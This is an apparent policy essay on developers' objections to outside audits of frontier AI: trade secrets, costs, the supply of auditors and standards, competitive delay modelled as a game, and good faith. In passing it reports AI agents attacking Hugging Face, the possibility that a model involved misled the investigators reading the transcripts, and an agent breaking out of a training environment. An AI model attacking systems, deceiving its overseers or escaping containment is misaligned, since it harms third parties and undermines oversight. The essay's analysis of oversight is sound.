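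Hidden tests of the largest models might follow once enclaves work reliably across the many chips such a model needs. Song notes that attestation currently depends on particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which limits its use for companies that rely on those chips. Open-ended research on a model's internals will be harder to protect, because researchers decide what to try next by looking at what they have just found, and every detailed answer may reveal something secret.

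Technical tools can only partly answer the trade-secret objection. A controlled interface can search training data for test questions and report only a number. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI model summarise sensitive documents and leave out the details, though the auditor would need some assurance that the summary had omitted nothing important. Contracts and vetting still have to protect what an auditor learns from interviews and full documents, which make up most of the Illinois audit.

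Hazardous information poses a similar limit. An enclave can protect questions about a pathogen and hide the model's answers, but someone has to read dangerous answers closely to understand how the model failed and how to fix it. None of the three methods makes a hacking test safe for bystanders, either. An AI agent with internet access can do as much damage from inside an enclave as from any other computer.

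## The objection that verification costs too much

Even a check that leaks nothing costs money, and cryptographic checks need extra computing power. Developers who object to the cost may mean that they can't afford an audit, or that it achieves too little for its price. Opponents of audit laws also claim that good audits aren't yet available at any price, because qualified auditors and agreed standards are lacking.

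### What makes up the cost

The cost has four main parts, and most of it recurs with every audit:

| Part of the cost | At a low assurance level | At a higher level | How often the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' fees | A small team for a few weeks | Several specialist teams for months or years | Every audit |
| Computing for tests | Standard tests through an ordinary interface | Longer tests, repeats of the company's own tests, monitoring | Every audit |
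| The developer's staff time | Answering questions, supplying documents | Interviews across departments, collecting logs and decision records | Every audit, but probably most in the first |
| Engineering for safe access | Little, since the interface already exists | Secure workspaces, special accounts, tools for running auditors' programs beside the weights | Mostly once, then upkeep |

Audit fees are largely wages. If an audit takes ten people four months and the auditing firm charges $25,000 a month for each, the fee is $1 million. If 20 of the developer's employees each spend a quarter of those four months helping, the developer also loses 20 months of work, which at $50,000 a month costs another $1 million. Complaints about staff time deserve more sympathy than complaints about fees, because the people who can best answer an auditor's questions are often the ones who would otherwise be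 testing the next model.

Financial auditing suggests a similar split. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, makes many companies on the US stock market pay an independent auditor to examine their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. The Illinois AI audit must also assess internal controls, so the comparison is fairly close. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the agency that audits federal spending for Congress, cites a 2013 survey in which auditors' fees made up almost half of companies' spending on complying with the internal control rules. The rest included staff, software and travel, which are hard to separate from a company's other spending. If AI audits follow the same pattern, their total cost would be roughly double the auditor's fee.

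### Figures for AI audits

Evaluators usually work for developers under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, so there is little evidence of what anyone has paid. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. Automation could make audits cheaper, and a developer can spread its initial spending on secure access over many years. But Brundage and colleagues add that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel the savings.

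METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July 2026 provides a better figure for the cost of computing. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that they used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models. They spent six days at the company instead of the planned two. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work to examine, many of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. This was too much for three people to read, so they had AI models do most of the reading. The credits come to roughly $300 per transcript, although they also covered other experiments.

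METR took no payment, so the investigation doesn't show the market price of the investigators' time. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and they may have cost it less to provide than their face value. The investigation also covered only one incident. An annual audit could need far less computing if auditors mostly read policies and interviewed staff, or far more if they examined a year of agents' activity.

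Using AI to read the transcripts saves wages but makes the findings less certain. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that the investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. An auditor could use another company's model or have people reread a sample of the transcripts, but paying those people would reduce the savings.

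Some published estimates cover a government's own costs rather than the price of an audit. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that a state register of AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. This would pay for a website, staff and the handling of complaints, but not for any audits. The bill let the state charge auditors an enrolment fee to cover its administrative costs. If 20 auditors enrolled and their fees covered the full amount, each would owe $250,000 to $500,000 a year and would presumably pass this on to clients. The cost per auditor would be much lower if many more enrolled.

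### Cost as a share of revenue

The table compares three possible fees with three revenue figures: the $500 million a year above which Illinois requires an audit, a small company's revenue, and an invented $20 billion for a leading developer. The lowest and middle fees come from the estimates for AAL-1 and AAL-2. The highest, $5 million, stands in for "several million".

| Yearly audit fee | Small developer: $10 million | Illinois threshold: $500 million | Leading developer: $20 billion |
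|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 3% | 0.06% | 0.0015% |
| $1 million | 10% | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| $5 million | 50% | 1% | 0.025% |

Even if the developer's own costs double these figures, a $1 million audit costs 0.4% of revenue for a developer at the Illinois threshold and 0.01% for the leading developer. It costs the small developer a fifth of its revenue, which could easily be more than its profit.

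Small companies have borne a similar burden under Sarbanes-Oxley. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2006), as reported by Fox News, found that companies with a stock-market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents. Staff accountants at smaller firms spent up to 90% of their time on compliance. The $1 million AI audit would cost a company at the Illinois threshold 20 cents per $100 of revenue, much closer to what the large companies paid. But it would come on top of any financial audit.

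More recent figures also suggest that $1 million is ordinary for a company of that size. In a sample of 96 companies, GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company first had to have its controls audited. This implies that a typical company was already paying its auditors about $1.7 million. Fees generally levelled off the year after. GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all public companies.

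Congress exempted many small firms from the audit of financial controls because of the burden on them. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares don't need the audit, and a newly listed company with revenue under $1.235 billion can avoid it for up to five years. An AI developer that had just gone public with $800 million in revenue could therefore be exempt from the financial controls audit but would still need the AI audit that Illinois requires.

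Revenue measures what a company can pay, which may have little to do with how dangerous its models are. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, a developer that doesn't prioritise releasing products. A company like that could train a very capable model and earn so little that it would be exempt from Illinois's audit requirement, though it could probably still afford an audit. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model just large enough for the Illinois law to cover (10²⁶ operations) takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs $56 million. A $1 million audit would add less than 2% to that cost.

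Therefore, only developers that don't train frontier models have a real complaint about cost. In August 2025 California's legislature was also considering AB 1018, which would require outside audits of certain systems that make automated decisions. Such a rule can apply to businesses for which $300,000 is a lot of money. A law can avoid this problem by setting a threshold, as Illinois does, or by requiring less of smaller firms.

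Larger developers have a better argument about duplication. If several governments each require an audit, with different forms and deadlines, a company may pay repeatedly for much the same work. Illinois law partly addresses this by letting the state designate a federal law with equivalent audit and incident-reporting rules. A developer that follows the federal law then counts as complying with the Illinois one, but may still need audits for other states or the European Union. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing European rules with several state bills, suggests that a company compile one file for each model, using the report that the EU's Code of Practice already expects, and attach whatever else each state requires. The company would then avoid collecting the same evidence repeatedly, though an auditor might still have to judge it against more than one set of rules.

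### Whether the results justify the price

An affordable audit is still a waste of money if it reduces risk too little. An audit that costs $2 million in total pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss, the Illinois threshold for catastrophic damage, by 0.2 percentage points. A $10 million audit has to lower it by 1 percentage point. Nobody has measured how much AI audits reduce such risks, so people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about the value of audits. That disagreement is about how effective audits are, so a developer can't settle it by citing the fee.

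A company might also compare the cost of an audit with the penalty for skipping it. Latham & Watkins note that the maximum penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation, so a company that faced $2 million in audit costs and cared only about money would do better to pay the fine. Paying would no longer save it money the next time, when the maximum is $3 million.

Sarbanes-Oxley gives some idea of what compulsory audits achieve. Accountants at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, studied the audits of internal controls that the law requires at medium-sized companies. They concluded that costs had fallen in recent years and that the benefits to investors outweighed them, and they found no evidence that changing the requirement would encourage more companies to list on the stock market (Claims Journal, 2011).

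GAO later examined 100 companies that had corrected their published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Of those exempt from the controls audit, 73% reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses in them, compared with 59% of the others. This fits the idea that audits improve controls, but smaller companies may have weaker controls for other reasons. The comparison also leaves out companies that had no errors to correct or never found them.

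Allen (2025) told a House subcommittee that the controls audit may reduce young firms' investment in innovation and the results of that investment, and that such indirect costs may not depend on a firm's size. If this carried over to AI, a revenue threshold wouldn't spare every young developer these costs, because a developer can pass $500 million in revenue within a few years of its founding. According to Thomson Reuters, Coates, a Harvard professor and former general counsel of the SEC, replied that Allen's own study showed most audited companies benefiting, and that costs had not outweighed benefits even in the period it covered. But he thought a regulator should set the threshold, since it can correct a mistake faster than Congress can.

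### Whether enough auditors exist

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that nobody licensed AI auditors or kept a register of them when Illinois passed its law. Both helped to found a company that sells AI assurance, so they stand to gain from the profession they call for. There is also no official count of suitable organisations, but at least five have had more than ordinary access to frontier models: METR, Apollo Research, Irregular, and the British and American government institutes. The two institutes are unlikely to sell annual compliance audits, which leaves very few specialists for hire.

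But the number of people needed is also small. If ten developers each need a team of ten for four months a year, the industry needs 400 months of work, or about 33 people full-time. The Next Web reports that the European Union appointed 60 independent experts to its scientific panel on AI in June 2026. They advise regulators and don't sell audits, but their appointment suggests that 33 people with the right technical knowledge exist.

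It is hard to find people who understand frontier AI, are independent of its developers and know how to conduct an audit. Brundage and colleagues observe that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it, and that excluding all of them could leave too few. Specialist evaluators know how to test models but have less experience of checking whether a company follows its own procedures. Accounting firms have that experience but know less about testing models. Malackowski and Malackowski say that many evaluators also have research relationships with developers, and that the Illinois law forbids these. But the law forbids a financial interest, which a research relationship needn't involve.

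Because the market has so few clients, an auditor may hesitate to publish a finding that could lose it one of them. An auditor with five equally large clients, for example, gets 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors rely on a few large clients. They also worry that a small auditing firm might refuse to examine the riskiest models for fear of a lawsuit it couldn't afford.

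Mixed teams could reduce several of these problems. *AI Audits* recommends that a large accounting firm lead the audit, with a specialist evaluator and, if needed, a security firm working under it. The accounting firm has many other clients and is used to checking records, while the evaluator can tell whether those records make technical sense. Such a team would probably cost more than a single small firm, and its members would need to agree on who is responsible for the conclusion.

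### Whether there are standards to audit against

Trade associations have argued that audit laws are premature because accepted standards don't yet exist. The strength of this argument depends on what the auditor has to decide. An auditor checking whether a company ran a promised test needs the promise and the records, not agreement on which test is best. Illinois asks mainly for this kind of check, so each company's own framework supplies most of the standard. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release would require a standard for safety, on which there is much less agreement.

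Several partial standards existed by late 2026. AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI, covers matters such as who the evaluator is, what it could examine and what it may publish. It also says payment shouldn't depend on the results. Europe has its Code of Practice. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls the 2023 risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, the only generally recognised one of its kind. The framework is voluntary and covers AI in general.

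Illinois also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but auditors have little experience applying these to frontier AI. Two auditors could do different amounts of work, charge very different prices and both claim to have complied. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee, the California Board of Accountancy warned that audits under AB 1405 would vary in method and cost. A developer can reasonably ask for clearer rules before it signs a contract.

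States have begun to write rules for AI verifiers. California enacted SB 813 on September 9, 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 1, 2028, the same day the Illinois requirement begins, the state must certify organisations that verify AI, but developers do not have to hire one. An August amendment removed a plan for the state to develop minimum safety standards. The trade association BSA welcomed that change but still called the bill premature. The Transparency Coalition reports that AB 1405 also became law and bars unregistered auditors from offering AI audits. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors, and a proposed budget amendment put the cost of a study at $25,000 (Virginia General Assembly, *JCOTS*, 2026).

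### Whether demand creates supply

Supporters of compulsory audits reply that auditors and standards will appear once companies have to buy audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is good evidence for part of this. Congress passed it in 2002, before the standard for auditing internal controls was finished, and created a board to oversee auditors. The board adopted its first such standard in 2004, and larger companies became subject to the audit requirement that year. The early audits seem to have been more expensive than they needed to be, and in 2007 the board replaced the standard with one intended to drop unnecessary procedures. According to GAO, costs have fallen for companies of all sizes since 2004.

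When the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, large American accounting firms already audited the accounts of the companies it covered, so the law gave an existing profession more work. AI auditing may take longer to develop because it has to combine skills that different organisations now hold.

Malackowski and Malackowski give an older example. In 1894 an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical products, which were causing fires. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which still tests products today. The example shows that a testing profession can grow from almost nothing. But in their account the demand came from worried insurers, so it doesn't show that a law can produce a profession by a deadline. They also say that a way of measuring a new technology has always come before the profession. This is a problem for AI, because evaluators still disagree about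 how to measure many of its risks.

Illinois left almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits, whereas larger companies had more than two years under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Illinois timeline may give accounting firms enough time to recruit specialists and check whether developers follow their own frameworks, but it is probably too short to train auditors for AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners. They recommend an accreditation scheme and extra training for academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

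## The objection that verification slows a developer against its competitors

A developer pays the same audit fee whatever its rivals do, but a delay hurts it more if a rival keeps working. Developers worry that customers will move to whichever company has the best model, so that a company that holds back a finished model for outsiders to examine will lose business to one that doesn't. This objection counts against outside verification only if the check delays something that matters, competitors avoid the same delay, and the loss outweighs what the check achieves.

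### Which checks a release has to wait for

Some checks must finish before a developer releases a model, while others run alongside development or once a year. The European Code's report on external evaluations is due before release, so a late evaluation can delay the release. No release depends on the annual Illinois audit.

The British and American government institutes usually test models before release, but the developer decides whether to wait for the results. The institutes' report on OpenAI's o1 warned readers not to treat the findings as a verdict on whether the model was safe or appropriate to release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

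On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's internal controls work. The accord is voluntary and doesn't require companies to wait for the auditor before a release.

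Embedded evaluators, such as the METR staff at Anthropic, work beside the developer's own teams. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists their tasks as verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring figures such as the share of the company's research that AI performs. None of these tasks requires the company to stop work.

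| Demand | When the check takes place | Whether a release has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| European Code of Practice | Before release | Yes, unless the company qualifies for an exemption |
| Government institutes' testing | Usually before release | Only if the developer chooses to wait |
| Illinois audit | Once a year | No |
| White House accord | During training and deployment | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuously | No |
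| Capability limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 | Before a developer passes each limit | Yes, at each limit |

The complaint about delay therefore applies to the European Code and OpenAI's own proposal, but hardly to the Illinois audit requirement, which trade associations opposed.

### How long evaluators have had

The best-known complaint about time came from the evaluator METR, which had less time to test o3 than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, in April 2025. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* (Field, 2025) reports that METR also wanted more access to data and to the model's internal reasoning, and thought these limits prevented "robust capability assessments". OpenAI later said it was exploring ways to share more data. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's explanation that it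 used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected o3 to perform better with more effort from testers, so the short test may have understated what the model could do.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to each of several models before release. It was two to three weeks for GPT-5, three to five weeks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok 4. xAI reported its own figure and didn't name the evaluators. Other evaluators of the same models may have had less time. Anthropic's evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 2026 the evaluator Irregular usually had two or three days.

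These periods are short compared with the time between releases. OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and GPT-5 followed 16 weeks later. The longest outside test of GPT-5 took up less than a fifth of that interval. Releases have since become more frequent. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute in early September 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced the next version in November, so the two came out perhaps two or three months apart. The 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues infer from the European Code would take up a third to a half of that time. An AAL-2 audit lasts months, so it could not finish before every release and has to cover the company instead of each model.

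But an evaluator can work while the developer runs its own tests and prepares to serve customers, so the evaluation delays release only if it takes longer than that work. If the developer needs three weeks, a three-week evaluation adds no delay and a four-week evaluation adds one week.

A developer can let outside testing start earlier by giving evaluators an unfinished version of the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes sharing such versions before release. But the finished model may behave differently, as the two government institutes warned about o1.

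For gpt-oss, OpenAI instead had outsiders review its own safety experiments. Anyone can download this model's weights, so OpenAI could never recall it. The review took several weeks and led OpenAI to change the experiments, and the company was evidently willing to spend that time.

A delayed release does not necessarily delay research. According to the Future of Life Institute, outsiders finished testing GPT-5 after OpenAI had deployed it widely inside the company, so staff could use the model while customers waited. Such internal use reduces the competitive disadvantage of a delay, but it also means that a danger could appear inside the company before outsiders had finished testing for it.

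### A game with two developers

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI's leaders that progress may have to slow, but that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does what is best for itself, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A simple game with invented numbers can show when this applies to verification.

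In a simple model, two equal developers each choose whether to accept outside verification. Verification costs a developer 1 and brings it trust worth 3, perhaps from customers who would otherwise hesitate. A developer that accepts verification while its rival refuses also loses business worth *s* to that rival.

| | The rival verifies | The rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer verifies** | Both get 2 | The developer gets 2 − *s*, the rival gets *s* |
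| **The developer refuses** | The developer gets *s*, the rival gets 2 − *s* | Both get 0 |

If the rival verifies, the developer gets 2 by verifying and *s* by refusing. If the rival refuses, it gets 2 − *s* by verifying and 0 by refusing. In both cases, the developer does better by refusing if *s* is above 2 and by verifying if *s* is below 2, so it doesn't need to guess what its rival will do.

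If *s* is 3, a developer that verifies alone gets −1 while its rival gets 3. Both therefore refuse and get 0, although each would get 2 if both verified. If *s* is 1, a developer gains from verifying even if its rival doesn't, so both verify without being forced.

A rule that binds both developers gives each of them 2, however large *s* is. This makes both better off when *s* is above 2, and when *s* is below 2 the rule only requires what they would have done anyway. A developer that says it can't verify because its rivals won't is therefore giving at least as good a reason for a common rule as for an exemption.

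The value of *s* depends heavily on the kind of check. If a developer loses half a unit of business for each week of delay, a check that delays a release by three weeks makes *s* 1.5, and the developer should accept it even if its rival doesn't. A six-week delay makes *s* 3, and the developer should refuse the check unless a rule requires it of everyone. An annual audit that doesn't delay any release makes *s* close to zero.

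More generally, refusing is better when *s* exceeds the value of the trust minus the cost of the check. The result also depends on verification being worth its cost. If the trust were worth only 0.5, a common rule would leave each developer with −0.5, and both would have a good objection to the check that had nothing to do with competition. The game also leaves out the public, which might benefit enough to justify a rule that both developers dislike.

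A voluntary promise does not change the game in the same way. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". If *s* is 3, a company that quietly breaks its promise while its rival keeps it gains 1. The accord would hold only if the damage to the company's reputation from breaking it were greater than 1.

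### Rivals outside the rule's reach

An American rule may not bind a developer in China. Suppose the two developers in the game both verify, and each loses business worth *f* to a foreign company that doesn't have to. Each then gets 2 − *f*, which is still better than if neither verified as long as *f* is below 2. Foreign competition therefore defeats the case for a rule only if verification gives the foreign company a large advantage.

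How much verification slows a developer against its competitors depends on whether the check delays only releases or also the development of new models. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead and releases five models a year. If a four-week check delays each release but researchers keep working on the next model, each model comes out four weeks later than it otherwise would. The developer's lead shrinks from 26 weeks to 22 and stays there. If all development stops during each check, the developer loses 20 weeks a year, and its lead disappears in less than 16 months. Neither the European Code nor the Illinois law requires development to stop.

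The argument about China is much stronger against a halt to AI development than against an audit. *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote when all three worked at OpenAI, says that stopping the creation of superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, because the number of developers is growing and the cost of building superintelligence is falling. An evaluator who works in a company's offices needs only that company's permission, or a law in the company's country.

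Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he proposes a law whose five elements include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, so he evidently doesn't think outside verification would give China the lead. He also asks the United States to keep its export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety, since those controls could protect an American lead without exempting American companies from checks.

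Outside testing is not limited to American developers, and not all of them appear to undergo it. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, the Chinese company Z.ai reported evaluations by an academy under China's industry ministry, and said it had given outsiders a version of its model without safety training. The academy may not be independent of the Chinese government, but it is at least outside the company. The institute found no mention of outside testing for China's DeepSeek and Alibaba or for the American company Meta.

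A shared rule with China would answer the objection more fully, but it seems unlikely soon. On October 2, shortly after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November Amodei nevertheless praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Either government could use a hotline to warn the other of an accident, but it wouldn't show whether a developer has tested its models.

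### Leads of only a few weeks

A delay for outside checks is more likely to erase a two-week lead than a six-month lead. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. At that rate, a developer that halts development for four weeks loses as much progress as it would have lost in more than seven weeks before the speedup.

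A common rule that delays every developer equally doesn't change who is ahead, but the delay may be unequal. Charnock and colleagues recommend deeper checks for larger jumps in ability, so the leading developer may face the longest delay. Suppose it finishes a model two weeks before its rival but needs a six-week check, while the rival's smaller advance needs only three. The rival then releases its model a week before the leader does.

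A shortage of evaluators could have the same effect if a developer had to wait behind a competitor. Both problems are reasons to set a deadline for the check and to pay for enough evaluators, but a deadline also gives the developer a reason to stall. If an evaluator has 20 business days and the developer takes ten of them to supply a working model, the evaluator loses half its testing time. The count should therefore start only when the evaluator has the access and documents it needs.

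If no company may pass a certain level of capability until it meets a safety standard, a company with a small lead has to stop there while the others catch up. A limit that slowed every company's progress equally would instead tend to preserve that lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower pace, so its competitors had reason to ask which kind of limit it wanted.

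### What developers will do only together

Anthropic promised in its early safety policy to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a statement criticising Anthropic cited that decision in November, The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. By then, Amodei was arguing that companies should coordinate to slow down.

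Amodei's September plan separates the steps a company can take alone from those that require coordination. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and called on governments to require them of other frontier companies. Amodei wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. In terms of the game, Anthropic acted as if *s* were below 2 for embedded evaluators and above 2 for a slowdown.

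OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a similar view in a September essay, arguing that voluntary safety commitments should become mandatory and be enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies (Mink, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

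On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In September, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a training environment. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A developer can therefore pause on its own after a serious incident, but OpenAI doesn't want to rely on that.

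Their preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower scores are better. Pachocki had published OpenAI's scores the week before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his admission that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures was more important.

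Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own figures in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan called perplexity an excellent research tool but thought a limit based on it would have drawbacks that other measures would need to offset. Kaplan also noted that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Models can therefore become more capable while their perplexity stays the same.

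Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* reports that openly available reasoning models at the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best such models did overall. If the same is true of closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

In the exchange, one developer disclosed competitive information and another quickly did the same. This is weak evidence that they would also delay their products for each other, which would be a far greater sacrifice. A law requiring such delays doesn't seem close either. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

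Any agreement to slow down would also need outside verification, because each developer would want to know that the others were complying. In the game, a developer that secretly breaks a common rule gets a payoff of *s* instead of 2. If *s* is 3 and the penalty for cheating is 4, the rule deters cheating only if the chance of being caught is above one in four. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to limit the pace of AI. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would check that companies stay within the limits or what would happen if one didn't.

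A controlled interface could report a model's perplexity without exposing its weights, but an evaluator would also need to know that the company wasn't training a stronger model in secret. If a developer will slow down only when its rivals do, it therefore has a competitive reason to want evaluators inside every developer's offices, including its own.

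## Whether the objections are made in good faith

An objection is self-serving if the objector would keep making it after the stated reason no longer applied. Suppose a developer objects that audits would expose its model weights. If someone then designs an audit that never touches the weights and the developer opposes it just as firmly, protecting the weights was not its real reason, or not its only one.

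A self-serving objection can still be correct. For example, a company that dislikes scrutiny may be right that good auditors are scarce. Motives still matter because only the developer can easily check some of its claims, such as whether a redacted passage contains a trade secret, so outsiders have to decide how far to believe it. Motives also affect whether developers will drop their opposition once lawmakers fix the problem they complain about.

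Nobody can observe a company's motives directly, but its conduct offers three tests:

1. Does it already show the same material to other outsiders, such as financial auditors, possible buyers, contractors, or penetration testers, whom companies hire to try to break into their systems?
2. Does it accept an alternative that protects whatever it says is at risk?
3. Does it tell lawmakers the same thing it tells the public?

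### What developers already show other outsiders

Companies routinely let outsiders see confidential material, though not always the material a safety auditor would need:

| Outsider | What the outsider typically sees | Overlap with a safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor | Accounts, contracts, financial controls | Similar methods, but mostly different material |
| Possible buyer or large investor | Finances, business plans, legal risks | Some, mainly plans for future models |
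| Penetration tester | Weaknesses in the company's security | Large, if the audit covers security |
| Contractor that helps train or test models | Training guidance, unreleased models | Large |

The most popular comparison is with financial auditors. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, a page that tracks a New York bill, reproduces a memo by the bill's sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes. He argues that large developers already have their accounts audited and should have their safety plans checked in the same way. Financial audits show that a company can open its records to an outsider bound to secrecy, but not that it has already shared its most sensitive safety material, because an accountant has no reason to read a biological threat model.

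Contractors that handle training guidance or run hacking tests are a closer match, as are the two government institutes that have seen known weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic can't consistently claim that no outsider may see such things. They can still argue that each additional person adds some risk, which they accept from contractors because they need the work done.

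There is little public evidence about developers' dealings with buyers and penetration testers, because their contracts are private. A penetration tester who succeeds learns exactly how to break into a developer's systems, which is about as dangerous as anything a security auditor would find. A developer that hired penetration testers but refused security auditors would therefore need a reason other than the danger of what the auditors would learn.

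One possible reason is that a contractor reports to the company, while an auditor may report to someone else. The history of California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, gives some support to this suspicion. An early version of the bill would have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside safety testers from reporting concerns about catastrophic risk to the state's Attorney General. Legislators later removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, among changes meant to satisfy the bill's opponents, though testers could still see the material.

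### California's two audit clauses

California first tried to require audits of frontier developers in 2024, with SB 1047. From 2028, the bill would have required developers to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

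SB 1047's accreditation scheme is relevant because trade associations later complained that Illinois had none. But opposition to the bill is a poor test of their sincerity, since someone with no objection to audits could easily have opposed its other provisions. It also required developers to be able to shut down their models, and it set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat offences.

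Rejecting a protected alternative is weaker evidence of bad faith when the alternative is part of a bill that sincere objectors would often reject for other reasons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an objection is equally likely to be sincere or self-serving, and that self-serving objectors reject the alternative 90% of the time. If sincere objectors reject it 30% of the time, a rejection raises the chance that the objection is self-serving from 50% to 75%. If the alternative is part of a bill that sincere objectors would reject 80% of the time for other reasons, the chance rises only to about 53%.

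SB 53 offers a better test. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts whose report called third-party risk assessment essential. In July 2025 the committee added an annual audit of whether each large developer followed its own safety protocol. The committee's *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for that hearing, shows how much the clause conceded to the usual objections:

- The duty would begin only in 2030, to give the auditing profession time to grow.
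- The developer would keep the full report and send the Attorney General only a high-level summary.
- The summary would be exempt from public-records requests.
- The Attorney General's annual report would combine information from several companies and leave out trade secrets.

The audit clause was gone by September. A second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists its removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The clause had called for a confidential audit of documents, more than four years away, and opponents still got it removed. This is the best evidence in the California record that some opponents disliked audits for reasons that confidentiality and extra time could not fix.

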